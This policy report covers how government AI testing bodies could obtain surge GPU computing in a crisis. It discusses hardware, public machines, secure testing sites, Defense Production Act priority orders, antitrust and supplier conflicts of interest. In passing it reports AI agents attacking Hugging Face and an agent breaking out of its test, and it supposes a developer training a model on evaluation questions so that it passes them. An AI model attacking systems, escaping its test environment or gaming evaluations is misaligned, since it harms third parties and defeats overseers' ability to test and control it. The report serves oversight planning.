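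The $20 million search for rare abilities is a hundred times larger. By the same two methods, it would take 6,000 to 85,000 H100s for three days, or 600 to 8,500 for a month. One large public machine could run it in a month, but officials who needed the answer in three days might have to use a technology firm's machines.

### Memory, links and software

A suitable machine needs enough GPU memory to hold the model, not just fast arithmetic. GLM-5.2, the open-weight model that Hugging Face used in July, takes up about 1.5 terabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so one copy needs at least 19 of them, or three standard servers of eight. Each Summit node had 96 gigabytes of GPU memory across its six GPUs, so a copy would have needed 16 nodes, with almost no room left for the text the model was working on, which grows large when agents work for hours.

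A GPU has to read the model's weights from memory for each new piece of text it produces, and this often takes longer than the arithmetic. An H100 reads 3.35 terabytes a second and a V100 reads 0.9. By memory speed, the 2020 pool was equal to about 13,400 H100s, twice as many as by arithmetic speed. Older supercomputers are therefore somewhat better at inference than you would expect from their arithmetic speed, if the model fits in memory.

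**Links between chips.** GPUs that split a model between them must constantly exchange partial results. H100s in the same server exchange data at up to 900 gigabytes a second and V100s at up to 300, but the links between Summit's nodes carried only 25 gigabytes a second, so a model spread over 16 nodes would have produced each token slowly. That delay is tolerable when thousands of short attempts run in parallel, but it is a serious handicap for an agent that must take hundreds of steps in order.

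**Software.** NVIDIA dropped the V100 from new versions of its programming tools in 2025. Oak Ridge had already retired Summit, which used that chip, in November 2024. Summit's successor, Frontier, uses AMD chips, as does El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore, and Argonne's Aurora uses Intel's. The common programs for running open-weight models work on AMD chips but less reliably on Intel's. Closed models are harder to move because their developers write software for particular hardware. Google uses its own chips, and Anthropic partly uses Amazon's. Moving a closed model to a national laboratory could take engineers weeks, even with the developer's full help.

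Most supercomputers run jobs that start, finish and release their nodes, often with a limit of a day or two, but a chatbot has to be available all the time. Reuther and colleagues say that an ordinary job queue usually can't handle requests that need an answer within seconds. Such requests need a permanent service that adds nodes as demand rises. Cloud firms use Kubernetes for this, and developers are working on several ways to combine it with Slurm.

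Many evaluations could run as queued jobs, without a permanent service. Since nobody is waiting for a reply, a job could load the model, work through a list of tasks and stop. Agent tests are harder to run because each agent needs an isolated computer on which it can install programs and run commands, and many centres don't let users create those. Round-the-clock monitoring of a dangerous agent would need a permanent service. Argonne already runs one for its own users, who can send text to open-weight models without waiting for a job to start. A public centre can evidently do this, but the service would have to be working before the crisis.

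### Who owns AI computing now

When the Consortium began, the US government owned the fastest computer in the world. Governments and universities have since fallen far behind companies in AI computing. According to Epoch AI, the private sector's share rose from 40 per cent in 2019 to 80 per cent in 2025, because companies' total capacity grew 2.7-fold a year while the public sector's grew 1.8-fold. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI Supercomputers* puts the public share in 2025 at just under 20 per cent, with public-private partnerships making up the rest. If both sectors grew at the same rates for another year, the public share would be about 14 per cent in 2026.

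Even 14 per cent is probably far too high an estimate of the share of AI compute that governments and universities own. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) put the world's total in May at around 20 million H100-equivalents, and 14 per cent of that is 2.8 million. El Capitan, the largest public machine that Epoch knew of in May 2025, is equivalent to about 44,000 H100s, so governments and universities would need more than 60 such machines to reach that share. The older figures are probably too high because they come from a list of known clusters, and companies disclose less about theirs than governments do.

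Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the total at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Of the five, only Amazon, Google and Microsoft belonged to the Consortium.

Companies that use AI chips often don't own them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. Together the five probably used less than half of the AI computing then in service. The rest went to smaller developers, cloud customers, and systems that choose advertisements and videos. A government investigating one leading developer could therefore look for machines elsewhere, although some of the cloud firms it approached would have that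 developer as a major customer.

### How much of it is idle?

Published figures for idle capacity range from about a fifth to 95 per cent because they measure different things. Epoch says that AI data centres typically draw 60 to 80 per cent of their maximum power, owing to idle time and maintenance. Power draw is only a rough guide to idle capacity, since an idle chip still uses some electricity and a busy one may not use its maximum.

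The highest estimate of idle capacity comes from Cast AI, a company that sells software for cutting cloud bills. According to TechRadar's *'5% utilization is a math fail'*, Cast AI measured tens of thousands of cloud clusters belonging to its customers and other firms, and found that the average GPU was doing useful work 5 per cent of the time. Cast AI benefits from reporting low utilization. Even if the figure is right, the cloud provider can't lend those GPUs to anybody else, because a customer has already paid for them.

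A university cluster is a better guide to how much computing time a scheduler could make available. University of Chicago's *Utilization* reports that users had booked 77.7 per cent of one cluster's available GPU-hours so far in 2026. The remaining 22.3 per cent, about 230,000 GPU-hours, was probably scattered in small gaps. The cluster's managers also say that their scheduler records which GPUs are assigned to a job but not whether they are busy.

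Prices suggest that little computing capacity is idle. Epoch reports that GPU rents rose about 30 per cent in the first months of 2026. The price of an H100, by then a four-year-old chip, rose another 22 per cent in the month to early September because companies could not get newer chips. An emergency pool would therefore mostly have to interrupt work already running, as Frontera did in 2020.

But the interruption could be very small. OpenAI used about half of its computing in 2025 for research and training, which it can pause more easily than its service to a billion users. One per cent of that half was about 8,700 H100-equivalents, more than the whole Consortium pool.

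The work could also run on rented machines. At $3.28 an hour each, 6,300 H100s would cost about $15 million a month, which is one and a half times CAISSI's annual budget but a small sum for the federal government. According to Burt, Microsoft promised the Genesis Mission $40 million in credits. At the same hourly rate, that would pay for about 460 H100s over the three years of the offer, or 17,000 for a single month. Microsoft's own prices may well be higher, and even a customer with enough money could have trouble finding thousands of free GPUs in one place.

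### The public machines

The table uses the same conversion as for the V100s. It shows peak speed at 16 bits and ignores differences in memory and software.

| Machine | Operator | GPUs | Rough equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan | Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory | 44,544 AMD | 44,000 |
| JUPITER | Jülich research centre, Germany | About 24,000 NVIDIA | 24,000 |
| Frontier | Oak Ridge National Laboratory | About 37,600 AMD | 14,500 |
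| Isambard-AI | University of Bristol | 5,448 NVIDIA | 5,400 |
| The Consortium's pool, 2020 | 42 members | 49,800, mixed | 6,300 |

Isambard-AI alone nearly matches the AI capacity that the consortium's 42 members pooled in 2020. The agent test would use between 1 and 16 per cent of Isambard-AI for three days.

The Energy Department's El Capitan supercomputer does classified work on nuclear weapons, but Lawrence Livermore has a smaller machine of the same design, Tuolumne, for open research. The department announced several AI systems in 2025. Equinox, due at Argonne in the first half of 2026, was to have 10,000 of NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs, equivalent to about 23,000 H100s. Solstice, planned for the same laboratory, would have 100,000 Blackwell GPUs. Oak Ridge is to get two AMD machines, Lux and Discovery. Companies are paying for part of this equipment and will share the computing time on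 at least some of it, so the department may not be free to hand over a whole machine in an emergency.

**The National AI Research Resource** mainly lets researchers apply to use machines owned by others, including university and federal supercomputers and commercial clouds. The Texas centre that ran Frontera is building Horizon, which is planned to have about 4,000 Blackwell GPUs, equivalent to roughly 9,000 H100s. The resource's pilot also had a secure branch for sensitive information such as medical records. Such a branch could work well for studying private data, but its designers did not have to plan for a foreign intelligence service trying to steal a model.

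**Britain's AI Research Resource** consists of Isambard-AI and a smaller machine in Cambridge called Dawn. The government has promised to make the resource 20 times larger by 2030.

**EuroHPC** is a joint body of the European Union and its member states that buys supercomputers and allocates time on them. Its largest is JUPITER, and it has others in Finland, Italy and Spain. It is also adding "AI factories" to many of its sites to help companies and researchers train and use models.

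### Who could get time on them in a hurry?

The AI Security Institute has the best regular access, because it already has agreed priority on Britain's public machines. Neither the institute nor the government seems to have published a rule for what happens if the institute suddenly needs most of Isambard-AI. This might not matter much, since a few hundred GPUs would cover most tests and the institute could presumably get those through its ordinary priority.

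CAISSI does not appear to have guaranteed time on any large machine, but it could ask a laboratory director for a discretionary award. On Frontier, the larger of these awards are typically 20,000 node-hours, or about 31,000 H100-hours. The agent test would need between 4,300 and 61,000 H100-hours, so one award of that size might be enough. The director could approve it quickly, and it is too small to disturb many other users. For the first days of a crisis, an advance agreement with one or two directors might be as useful to CAISSI as a national reserve, though it would not cover a month-long search for rare abilities.

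EuroHPC has the clearest emergency route. Its 2021 founding regulation allows direct access to the EU's share of the machines, without the usual competition, for crisis management and work the EU considers essential to its security. The natural user in an AI crisis would be the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises the developers of general-purpose models. The office would still need software and staff ready to use the machines, and there is no sign that anyone has rehearsed using them this way.

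### Where can an unreleased model run?

Unreleased weights would not be safe on an open university machine, where thousands of users at many institutions log in from their own computers. In May 2020, while the Consortium was expanding, intruders with stolen login details broke into academic supercomputers in Britain, Germany and Switzerland. ARCHER, the national machine in Edinburgh, shut out its users for more than a week. Those intruders seem to have wanted computing power, but a spy could copy 1.5 terabytes of weights in under three and a half hours over a one-gigabit-per-second connection.

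That leaves three realistic places to test a secret model.

| Place | Who could see the tests | What testers could do | Likely delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own systems | The developer | Whatever it allows, including further training | Hours, if it cooperates |
| A classified facility | Cleared staff only | Almost anything, once the software works | Weeks, unless a copy is already there |
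| A paid connection | The developer or a cloud firm | Send text and read the replies | Minutes, up to the customer's limit |

The developer's own systems are the best choice when speed matters most. The weights stay where they are, the software already works, and the developer has more GPUs than any test is likely to need. METR and Redwood Research worked this way at OpenAI in July. But officials then have to trust the company they are investigating, or at least its machines.

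A classified facility solves that problem, and one has already been used this way. In 2025 OpenAI agreed to put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos that the laboratory moved to a classified network the same year. Venado has 2,560 GPUs, each about as fast as an H100, which is enough for the agent test on either estimate. Amazon and Microsoft also run separate clouds for secret government work. But leading developers replace their models every few months, so a copy installed last year would probably be the wrong one, and bringing in the right one would mean negotiating, moving the weights and adapting the software during the crisis. A developer and a laboratory could make that work much shorter by routinely installing each new model.

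Ordinary customers use closed models through a paid connection. Officials could do the same at once from any office, without moving the weights. But the model's safeguards would stay on unless the developer agreed to remove them. Hugging Face's staff ran into this problem when safeguards on commercial models blocked requests to read their attack log. Testers could not inspect the model's internals either, and usually could not train it further. Microsoft and Amazon also sell access to some OpenAI models running on their own machines, and Epoch notes that OpenAI does not have operational control of that computing. Officials could perhaps keep their questions from the developer by testing there, but they would have to trust the cloud firm instead.

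Encryption may eventually make more machines acceptable. H100s have a feature NVIDIA calls confidential computing, which runs a program in a sealed area of the chip designed to keep out even the computer's owner. The V100 had no similar feature. A developer could in principle send encrypted weights to a public machine without its administrators being able to read them. But researchers with physical access to the hardware have defeated this kind of protection, so the machine would still need a locked building and trustworthy staff.

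Released weights are much easier to deal with because anybody can already download them, so theft is no longer a concern. Officials could use Isambard-AI, Frontier or a rented cloud. For some of the work, though, a small isolated cluster would be safer than a large open one. If testers train the model further to bring out a dangerous ability, they create new weights that may be worth stealing, and their questions about weapons may be secret. An agent that might break out of its test, as OpenAI's did in July, also should not share a machine with other people's research. The rest of the work could run wherever there were free GPUs.

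## On what terms would firms and laboratories supply them?

A government AI body would do best to sign contracts for emergency capacity before a crisis, with at least one supplier that has no stake in the model being tested. Donations worked in 2020, but they depend on goodwill. GPUs may be sold out when a crisis begins, and the main American law for compelling supply will expire on 11 December 2026 unless Congress renews it. To test a closed model, the body would need the developer's cooperation whichever machines it used.

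### Four ways to get the machines

The table compares the options for a body that wants several hundred GPUs within three days.

| Arrangement | Speed | Cost to the body | Reliability | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donation | Days, if the owner is willing | None | Owner can refuse or stop | Poor if the donor built the model |
| Contract signed in advance | Hours | Yearly fee, plus the time used | Good, because a court can enforce it | Good if the body picks the supplier carefully |
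| Cloud time bought on the day | Minutes to weeks | Market price | Poor when GPUs are scarce | Fair, because the seller need not know the purpose |
| Compulsion | Hours to months, depending on prior approvals | Market price | Good while the law is in force | No better than the supplier's own |

**Donation.** The Consortium's statement of intent set no minimum contribution, so a member could have withdrawn its machines at any time. A gift to CAISSI would raise a legal question that hardly arose in 2020, because most users then were university researchers. The Antideficiency Act bars federal agencies from accepting voluntary services except in emergencies that threaten life or property. The commerce secretary has separate power to accept gifts for the department's work, so CAISSI could probably accept free computing time, but its lawyers should confirm this in advance.

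National laboratories are federal property, and one agency can pay another for services under the Economy Act of 1932. CAISSI and the Energy Department could sign an agreement now and leave the amount of computing blank. This would complete in advance some of the paperwork that officials at the computing reserve's 2024 exercise expected to take months.

The simplest advance contract would reserve GPUs for the body and keep them idle until it needed them. The test of 200 long agent tasks might need 60 to 850 H100s for three days. At the September 2026 rent of $3.28 per GPU-hour, holding 60 of them all year would cost $1.7 million, and holding 850 would cost $24 million, more than twice CAISSI's budget.

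Buying the right to interrupt other customers would be much cheaper than paying full rent. Cloud firms already sell interruptible time at a discount, and Amazon gives those customers two minutes' warning before it takes a machine back. A government AI body could pay a yearly fee for a firm to clear machines for it when needed. If the fee were 5 per cent of the full rent, which is only a guess, a claim on 850 H100s would cost about $1.2 million a year. The government could also offer firms business instead of a fee, as it does with airlines in the Civil Reserve Air Fleet.

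A contract can also cover matters that nobody has time to negotiate in an emergency, such as who may read the logs and how soon the supplier must delete the data. But somebody has to predict how much hardware will be needed and what type. A three-year contract for H100s might be of little use for a model that needs newer chips.

An agency could rent cloud computing when the crisis began. Federal rules let it skip competitive bidding when the need is urgent, and the agent test would cost only about $200,000. The difficulty is finding the GPUs. Cloud firms limit how many a new customer can rent, and they don't promise that any will be available. If a new model exposed thousands of software flaws, banks and software companies would want the same chips that week to check their own programs. The cloud firms' automatic systems might also suspend the agency's account, because some of the tests would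 look like preparations for a cyberattack.

### How a priority order works

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president put government orders ahead of other customers' orders. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) notes that the first Trump administration and the Biden administration both used the Act against COVID-19, including to prioritize vaccine contracts. The Defense Department places roughly 300,000 priority orders a year under the Act, mostly for routine military supplies.

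For something like cloud computing, the procedure has five steps:

1. **Approving the programme.** A cabinet secretary certifies in writing that the work promotes the national defense. The defense secretary does this for military work and the energy secretary for energy. The homeland security secretary covers nearly everything else, probably including CAISSI's tests.
2. **Authorising the agency.** The Commerce Department, which runs the system for most industrial goods and services, lets the agency put a priority rating on its orders. CAISSI belongs to the same department, which should help.
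3. **Placing the order.** The order gives its rating and a delivery date, carries an official's signature and tells the supplier that it is binding under the Act.
4. **Replying.** A firm that normally sells the service must accept. It can refuse a customer who rejects its usual terms, and if it can't deliver on time it must say when it could. It normally has 10 or 15 working days to answer, but an emergency order can demand an answer within 12 hours, or within six if the disaster has already happened.
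5. **Delivering.** If the firm can't serve everyone on time, it serves the government first. It also passes the rating on to its own suppliers, who must do the same.

The government pays the normal price. The Act protects the firm from damages if obeying the order makes it fail other customers. Wilful refusal is a crime punishable by up to a $10,000 fine and a year in prison. The fine is trivial for a large cloud firm, but the government can also ask a court to order compliance.

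Steps four and five could be quick enough for an AI crisis. The first two would probably cause the delay, because an agency that has never used the system would have to get two approvals during the crisis. CAISSI could request both in advance at almost no cost.

### Does it reach cloud computing?

An order for ordinary cloud time would probably be lawful, because the power covers services as well as materials, and cloud firms routinely rent out computers as a service.

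Dodge (2024), in *Creating a Public Cloud through the Defense Production Act*, makes the fullest argument for using the Act on AI computing, proposing that the government buy GPUs for a permanent public cloud and use priority orders to get them ahead of private buyers. The Act's definition of national defense includes protecting critical infrastructure, which Congress extended to "cyber-based" systems in 2003, and the government counts information technology as a critical sector. That reasoning applies particularly well to a search for flaws in the software of hospitals and power stations. Dodge concedes that the purchases could displace other important uses of scarce chips.

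Lawyers can disagree about what the president must find before issuing a priority order. Dodge and the Congressional Research Service both say that the material must be scarce and essential to the national defense, and that the government must have no other way to get it without causing real hardship in the civilian market. But the text of the Act appears to attach those conditions only to controlling the general distribution of a material among civilian buyers. On that reading, an agency that just wants its own order filled first doesn't have to show scarcity. The dispute may not matter much for GPUs at present. Their rents rose sharply in 2026 because companies could not get newer chips, which suggests they are scarce.

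The Act does not let the government seize a data centre, because Congress let the power to requisition property expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. The government has to act as a customer, which is difficult when a firm uses computers but doesn't rent them out. OpenAI, for example, could argue that it has no GPUs for sale. But OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their GPUs, so officials could place the order with the cloud firm that owns them. The Act also includes a broader power to allocate materials, services and facilities. This might cover a firm's own use of its computers, but governments have rarely used it since the Cold War.

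It is much more doubtful that the Act could force a developer to hand over a model's weights or supply a version without safeguards. In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the Act to make Anthropic drop limits on military use of its models. Supporters of such an order could argue that the developer already sells the model and the government only wants different terms. Opponents could reply that a version without safeguards is a new product, and that firms may refuse orders for things they don't supply. Courts have not settled the question, and a lawsuit could take longer than officials could wait. Officials should therefore rely on the Act only for computers and arrange access to models separately.

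Britain has a broader power, but using it would take longer to justify. Under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, ministers can make emergency regulations that requisition property, with or without compensation. Parliament must approve the regulations within a week, and they lapse after 30 days. Ministers did not use the power even for COVID-19, and the AI Security Institute is unlikely to need it because it has agreed priority on public machines.

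### Is the Act in force?

The Act is in force, but most of its powers expire unless Congress renews them, which it has recently done for a few months at a time. The powers lapsed in October 2025. In November Congress revived them until 30 January 2026, and a defence law passed in December extended them to 30 September, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). A stopgap budget law then extended them to 11 December 2026, according to its text in the Congressional Record (2026). The president signed that law on 2 September, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*.

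The law firm Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders* explains that if the Act lapsed again, agencies could not sign new priority contracts or add priority to existing ones. They could arguably still place new priority orders under an already rated contract that left the quantity open. This is another reason to sign early, since a body with an open-ended, rated cloud contract could probably order more GPUs during a lapse, while one without a contract would have to wait for Congress.

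The House may also narrow the power. A bill to renew the Act until 2031, which the House Committee on Financial Services approved by 41 votes to none in April 2026, would allow priority orders only during a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. It had no Senate counterpart by mid-August. The change would do little harm in an obvious AI crisis, because the president can quickly declare a national emergency. It would matter more at the start, when officials suspect that a model is dangerous and need the computers to find out. A president may not want to declare an emergency based only on suspicion, since the announcement could cause panic or lead criminals to the model.

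### Where would a civilian body stand in the queue?

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for something close to surge compute for the armed forces. It told the Defense Department to seek agreements with cloud firms and other owners of computing infrastructure that would guarantee the department priority access in a national emergency, so that it could make full use of AI in a major conflict.

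No such agreement appears to be public. The department may have made secret agreements, or may be relying on its ability to place priority orders. It already buys cloud services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle under a shared contract from 2022, so it could write priority into that contract or its successor without finding new suppliers.

The plan gives civilian agencies no claim to priority. If the Defense Department had a contract for priority and CAISSI did not, CAISSI would wait with the ordinary customers. Priority orders would only partly improve its position, because it would probably get the lower of the two grades, DO. The higher grade, DX, is for programmes of the greatest national urgency and needs approval from the top of the Defense Department. A firm must fill a DX order before any DO order that conflicts with it, and it ranks orders of the same grade by delivery date.

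The military might want a lot of computing at the same time. An AI system attacking power companies would concern both CAISI and the military's cyber forces, and officials might not know for days whether a foreign state was behind it. Suppliers could easily serve a body that needs a few hundred GPUs alongside the military, but only if someone has agreed to this beforehand.

The National Security Agency offers a way around this. It belongs to the Defense Department, so an agreement giving the department priority could cover the agency's tests of models' cyber abilities. CAISI could then ask the agency to order machines for both. That would work for cyber tests, but CAISI would lose some independence, and the agency has less reason to help with a model whose danger is chemical or biological.

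### The antitrust risk

American antitrust law forbids competitors to agree to raise prices, divide up customers or hold back output. Lending computers to the government does none of these things, but a pool brings rivals together to discuss how much capacity they have and what it costs, and that information could help them collude. In an AI crisis, they might also discuss delaying a new model until officials had tested it. Agreeing to the delay could look like a deal to hold back output, even if everyone's motive was safety.

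Chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September 2026, according to the Associated Press. They allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development. Public statements alone are weak evidence, because the Supreme Court ruled in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that plaintiffs must offer facts pointing to an actual agreement, not just similar behaviour. Still, the companies' lawyers will presumably be more nervous about joint meetings while the case continues. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety talks, but Sam Altman of OpenAI said that safety work need not wait for one.

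The Defense Production Act gives companies a defence against antitrust suits when they carry out a voluntary agreement approved under the Act. It also gives them a defence against breach-of-contract claims if they broke the contract mainly because they were carrying out the agreement in an emergency. These provisions do not expire with the rest of the Act, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025).

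Before an agreement is approved, the president must find that conditions may threaten the national defense or preparedness for it. A senior official then consults the companies at meetings that the government announces, chairs and records. The attorney general, after consulting the head of the Federal Trade Commission, must find that no alternative less harmful to competition would achieve the agreement's purpose. The government then publishes the agreement, which can last up to five years.

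President Trump recently took the first of these steps for the arms industry. In a memorandum to the defense secretary on 11 June 2026, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*, he found that conditions "may pose a direct threat to the national defense or its preparedness programs". This is almost exactly the Act's wording for starting a voluntary agreement. He could make a similar finding for AI computing with another memorandum.

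The remaining steps take too long to leave until a crisis. In March 2020 the president gave two departments the power to make voluntary agreements about medical supplies, and the resulting agreement took effect in August, nearly five months later. The Consortium went from its first talks to its first project in 15 days. Under a voluntary agreement dating from the 1990s, American shipping lines commit vessels to the military in advance and can plan together how to use them. An agreement on computing could work much the same way.

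Most of the antitrust problem would disappear if the government dealt with each supplier separately. Amazon would not need to know what Microsoft had promised, and the two would not need to sit on a shared board, as they did in 2020. For urgent questions, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could again offer to review companies' plans within seven days, as they did for pandemic plans in March 2020. Such a review would probably be enough for a lending scheme. A joint pause in releasing models would be harder to protect, because the Act's voluntary agreements are meant to increase supply.

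### When the supplier built the model

Nobody suspected the donors of 2020 of causing the pandemic, and they had ordinary reasons to help, including good publicity, the goodwill of the White House and a chance to introduce scientists to their cloud services. None of these gave them a stake in which drug a docking program ranked highest. In an AI crisis, the obvious supplier may be the company that built the model involved, and an unfavorable finding could cost it billions of dollars in sales or lead to lawsuits.

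Other technology firms also have conflicts of interest. Microsoft is a major shareholder in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google are major investors in Anthropic. Google also competes with both developers, so a damaging finding might help or hurt it, depending on the model. A firm that owns no shares in a developer may still have that developer as one of its largest customers. The national laboratories have fewer such ties, although they now partner with AI companies in the Genesis Mission.

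A conflicted supplier could do harm in several ways:

- **Refusal.** It could say that it has no machines to spare. That would be hard to believe from a large developer, since 850 H100s are about a twentieth of one per cent of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. But under a voluntary arrangement it would not have to give a reason at all.
- **Delay.** It could agree at once and then spend a week on the terms of access. This is harder to prove than refusal, and may not even be deliberate, because a company's lawyers have good reasons to be careful during a crisis.
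- **Sight of the tests.** It could read the questions and train the next version to pass them, or learn which weapons worry the government. It could also prepare its public defence before officials had finished.
- **Changing the model.** It could improve the safeguards halfway through. Customers would be safer, but officials would no longer be testing the model that caused the alarm.

There is no public evidence that a developer has done any of this to a government tester, but the precautions are easy enough to be worth taking.

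The most useful safeguard is a second supplier. If officials repeat even a tenth of the tests on a machine the developer does not control, a large difference in the results will show that something is wrong. This is easy for models with released weights. For a closed model, the developer would have to place a copy at a laboratory such as Los Alamos, where OpenAI agreed in 2025 to install one. The developer could also record a cryptographic hash of the weights, a short code calculated from the file, which changes if the file is altered. If officials calculated the hash themselves, they could then check that both machines held the same model.

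A contract can address some of the remaining problems. It could set a deadline for access, forbid the supplier from reading test material, training on it or delaying publication, and require the supplier to log everyone who opens the files. Officials would struggle to detect whether the supplier had read the material, so they should keep their most secret questions for a machine they trust. They should also publish who supplied the computing, as medical journals do with the funding of drug trials.

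Paying for computing also helps, because a testing body that depends on gifts may hesitate to offend the giver. AI developers could still bear the cost by paying a fixed annual fee into a public fund, which the testing body would spend with whichever supplier it chose. The Food and Drug Administration has similarly charged drug companies for reviewing their products since 1992, at rates that don't depend on the verdict. Britain has accepted more direct help. OpenAI and Anthropic promised credits to its new biology laboratory, while the AI Security Institute tests both companies' models. The laboratory has a different job from the institute, but ministers might find it awkward to confront a company that was supporting one of their projects.

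The case for relying on the developer is still strong, at least for the first few days. The developer already has the model running, knows its quirks and can raise a customer's limit in minutes. It also holds records that no outside supplier could provide, such as the transcripts OpenAI gave METR and Redwood Research after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. A developer that expects to deal with officials again has reason to keep their trust, and obstructing them during an emergency would invite much harsher laws.

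That argument is weakest when the company has the most to lose. OpenAI's incident did limited damage, and cooperating made the company look responsible. A developer facing ruin might behave differently, and officials could not know in advance which case they faced. It therefore makes sense to begin on the developer's machines while arranging an independent check, and to treat the early results as provisional until that check is done.

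### Has anyone proposed this for AI?

Nobody appears to have published a proposal to give government AI bodies extra computing in an emergency. Of the nearest plans, the National Strategic Computing Reserve was for emergencies but did not address AI, the AI Action Plan's clause was for the military, and Dodge's public cloud was a permanent service. A public cloud could provide surge computing if its managers were willing to interrupt ordinary users, but Dodge's paper is mainly about how to buy the chips.

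The gap may exist because the need is new and, for most tests, small. Until 2026 government AI bodies mainly ran planned evaluations with the developers' help, and could schedule them months ahead. People concerned about these bodies' capacity have also had more obvious things to ask for, such as larger budgets and a legal right to test models.

A first agreement could be short. It would need to state the number and type of GPUs, the maximum notice period, the price, which official can activate it and how long each activation lasts. Cohen and Patel's report on the reserve's exercise suggests that the most argument would be over who can activate it and for what. One answer is to let CAISSI's director claim up to 100 GPUs for a week without anyone else's approval, and to require a cabinet secretary's for more. At September's rent, 100 H100s cost about $55,000 a week, so a false alarm would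 do little harm.

Until 11 December 2026, or until a full-year budget passes, Congress's stopgap budget bars most agencies from starting activities that had no funding in the previous year. CAISI already pays for tests, so it could argue that a standby contract is part of its existing work. But the fee, guessed at $1.2 million, would cost as much as about five employees, and CAISI is already short of staff. It would be easier to start with an agreement under which a national laboratory charges only for the hours used.
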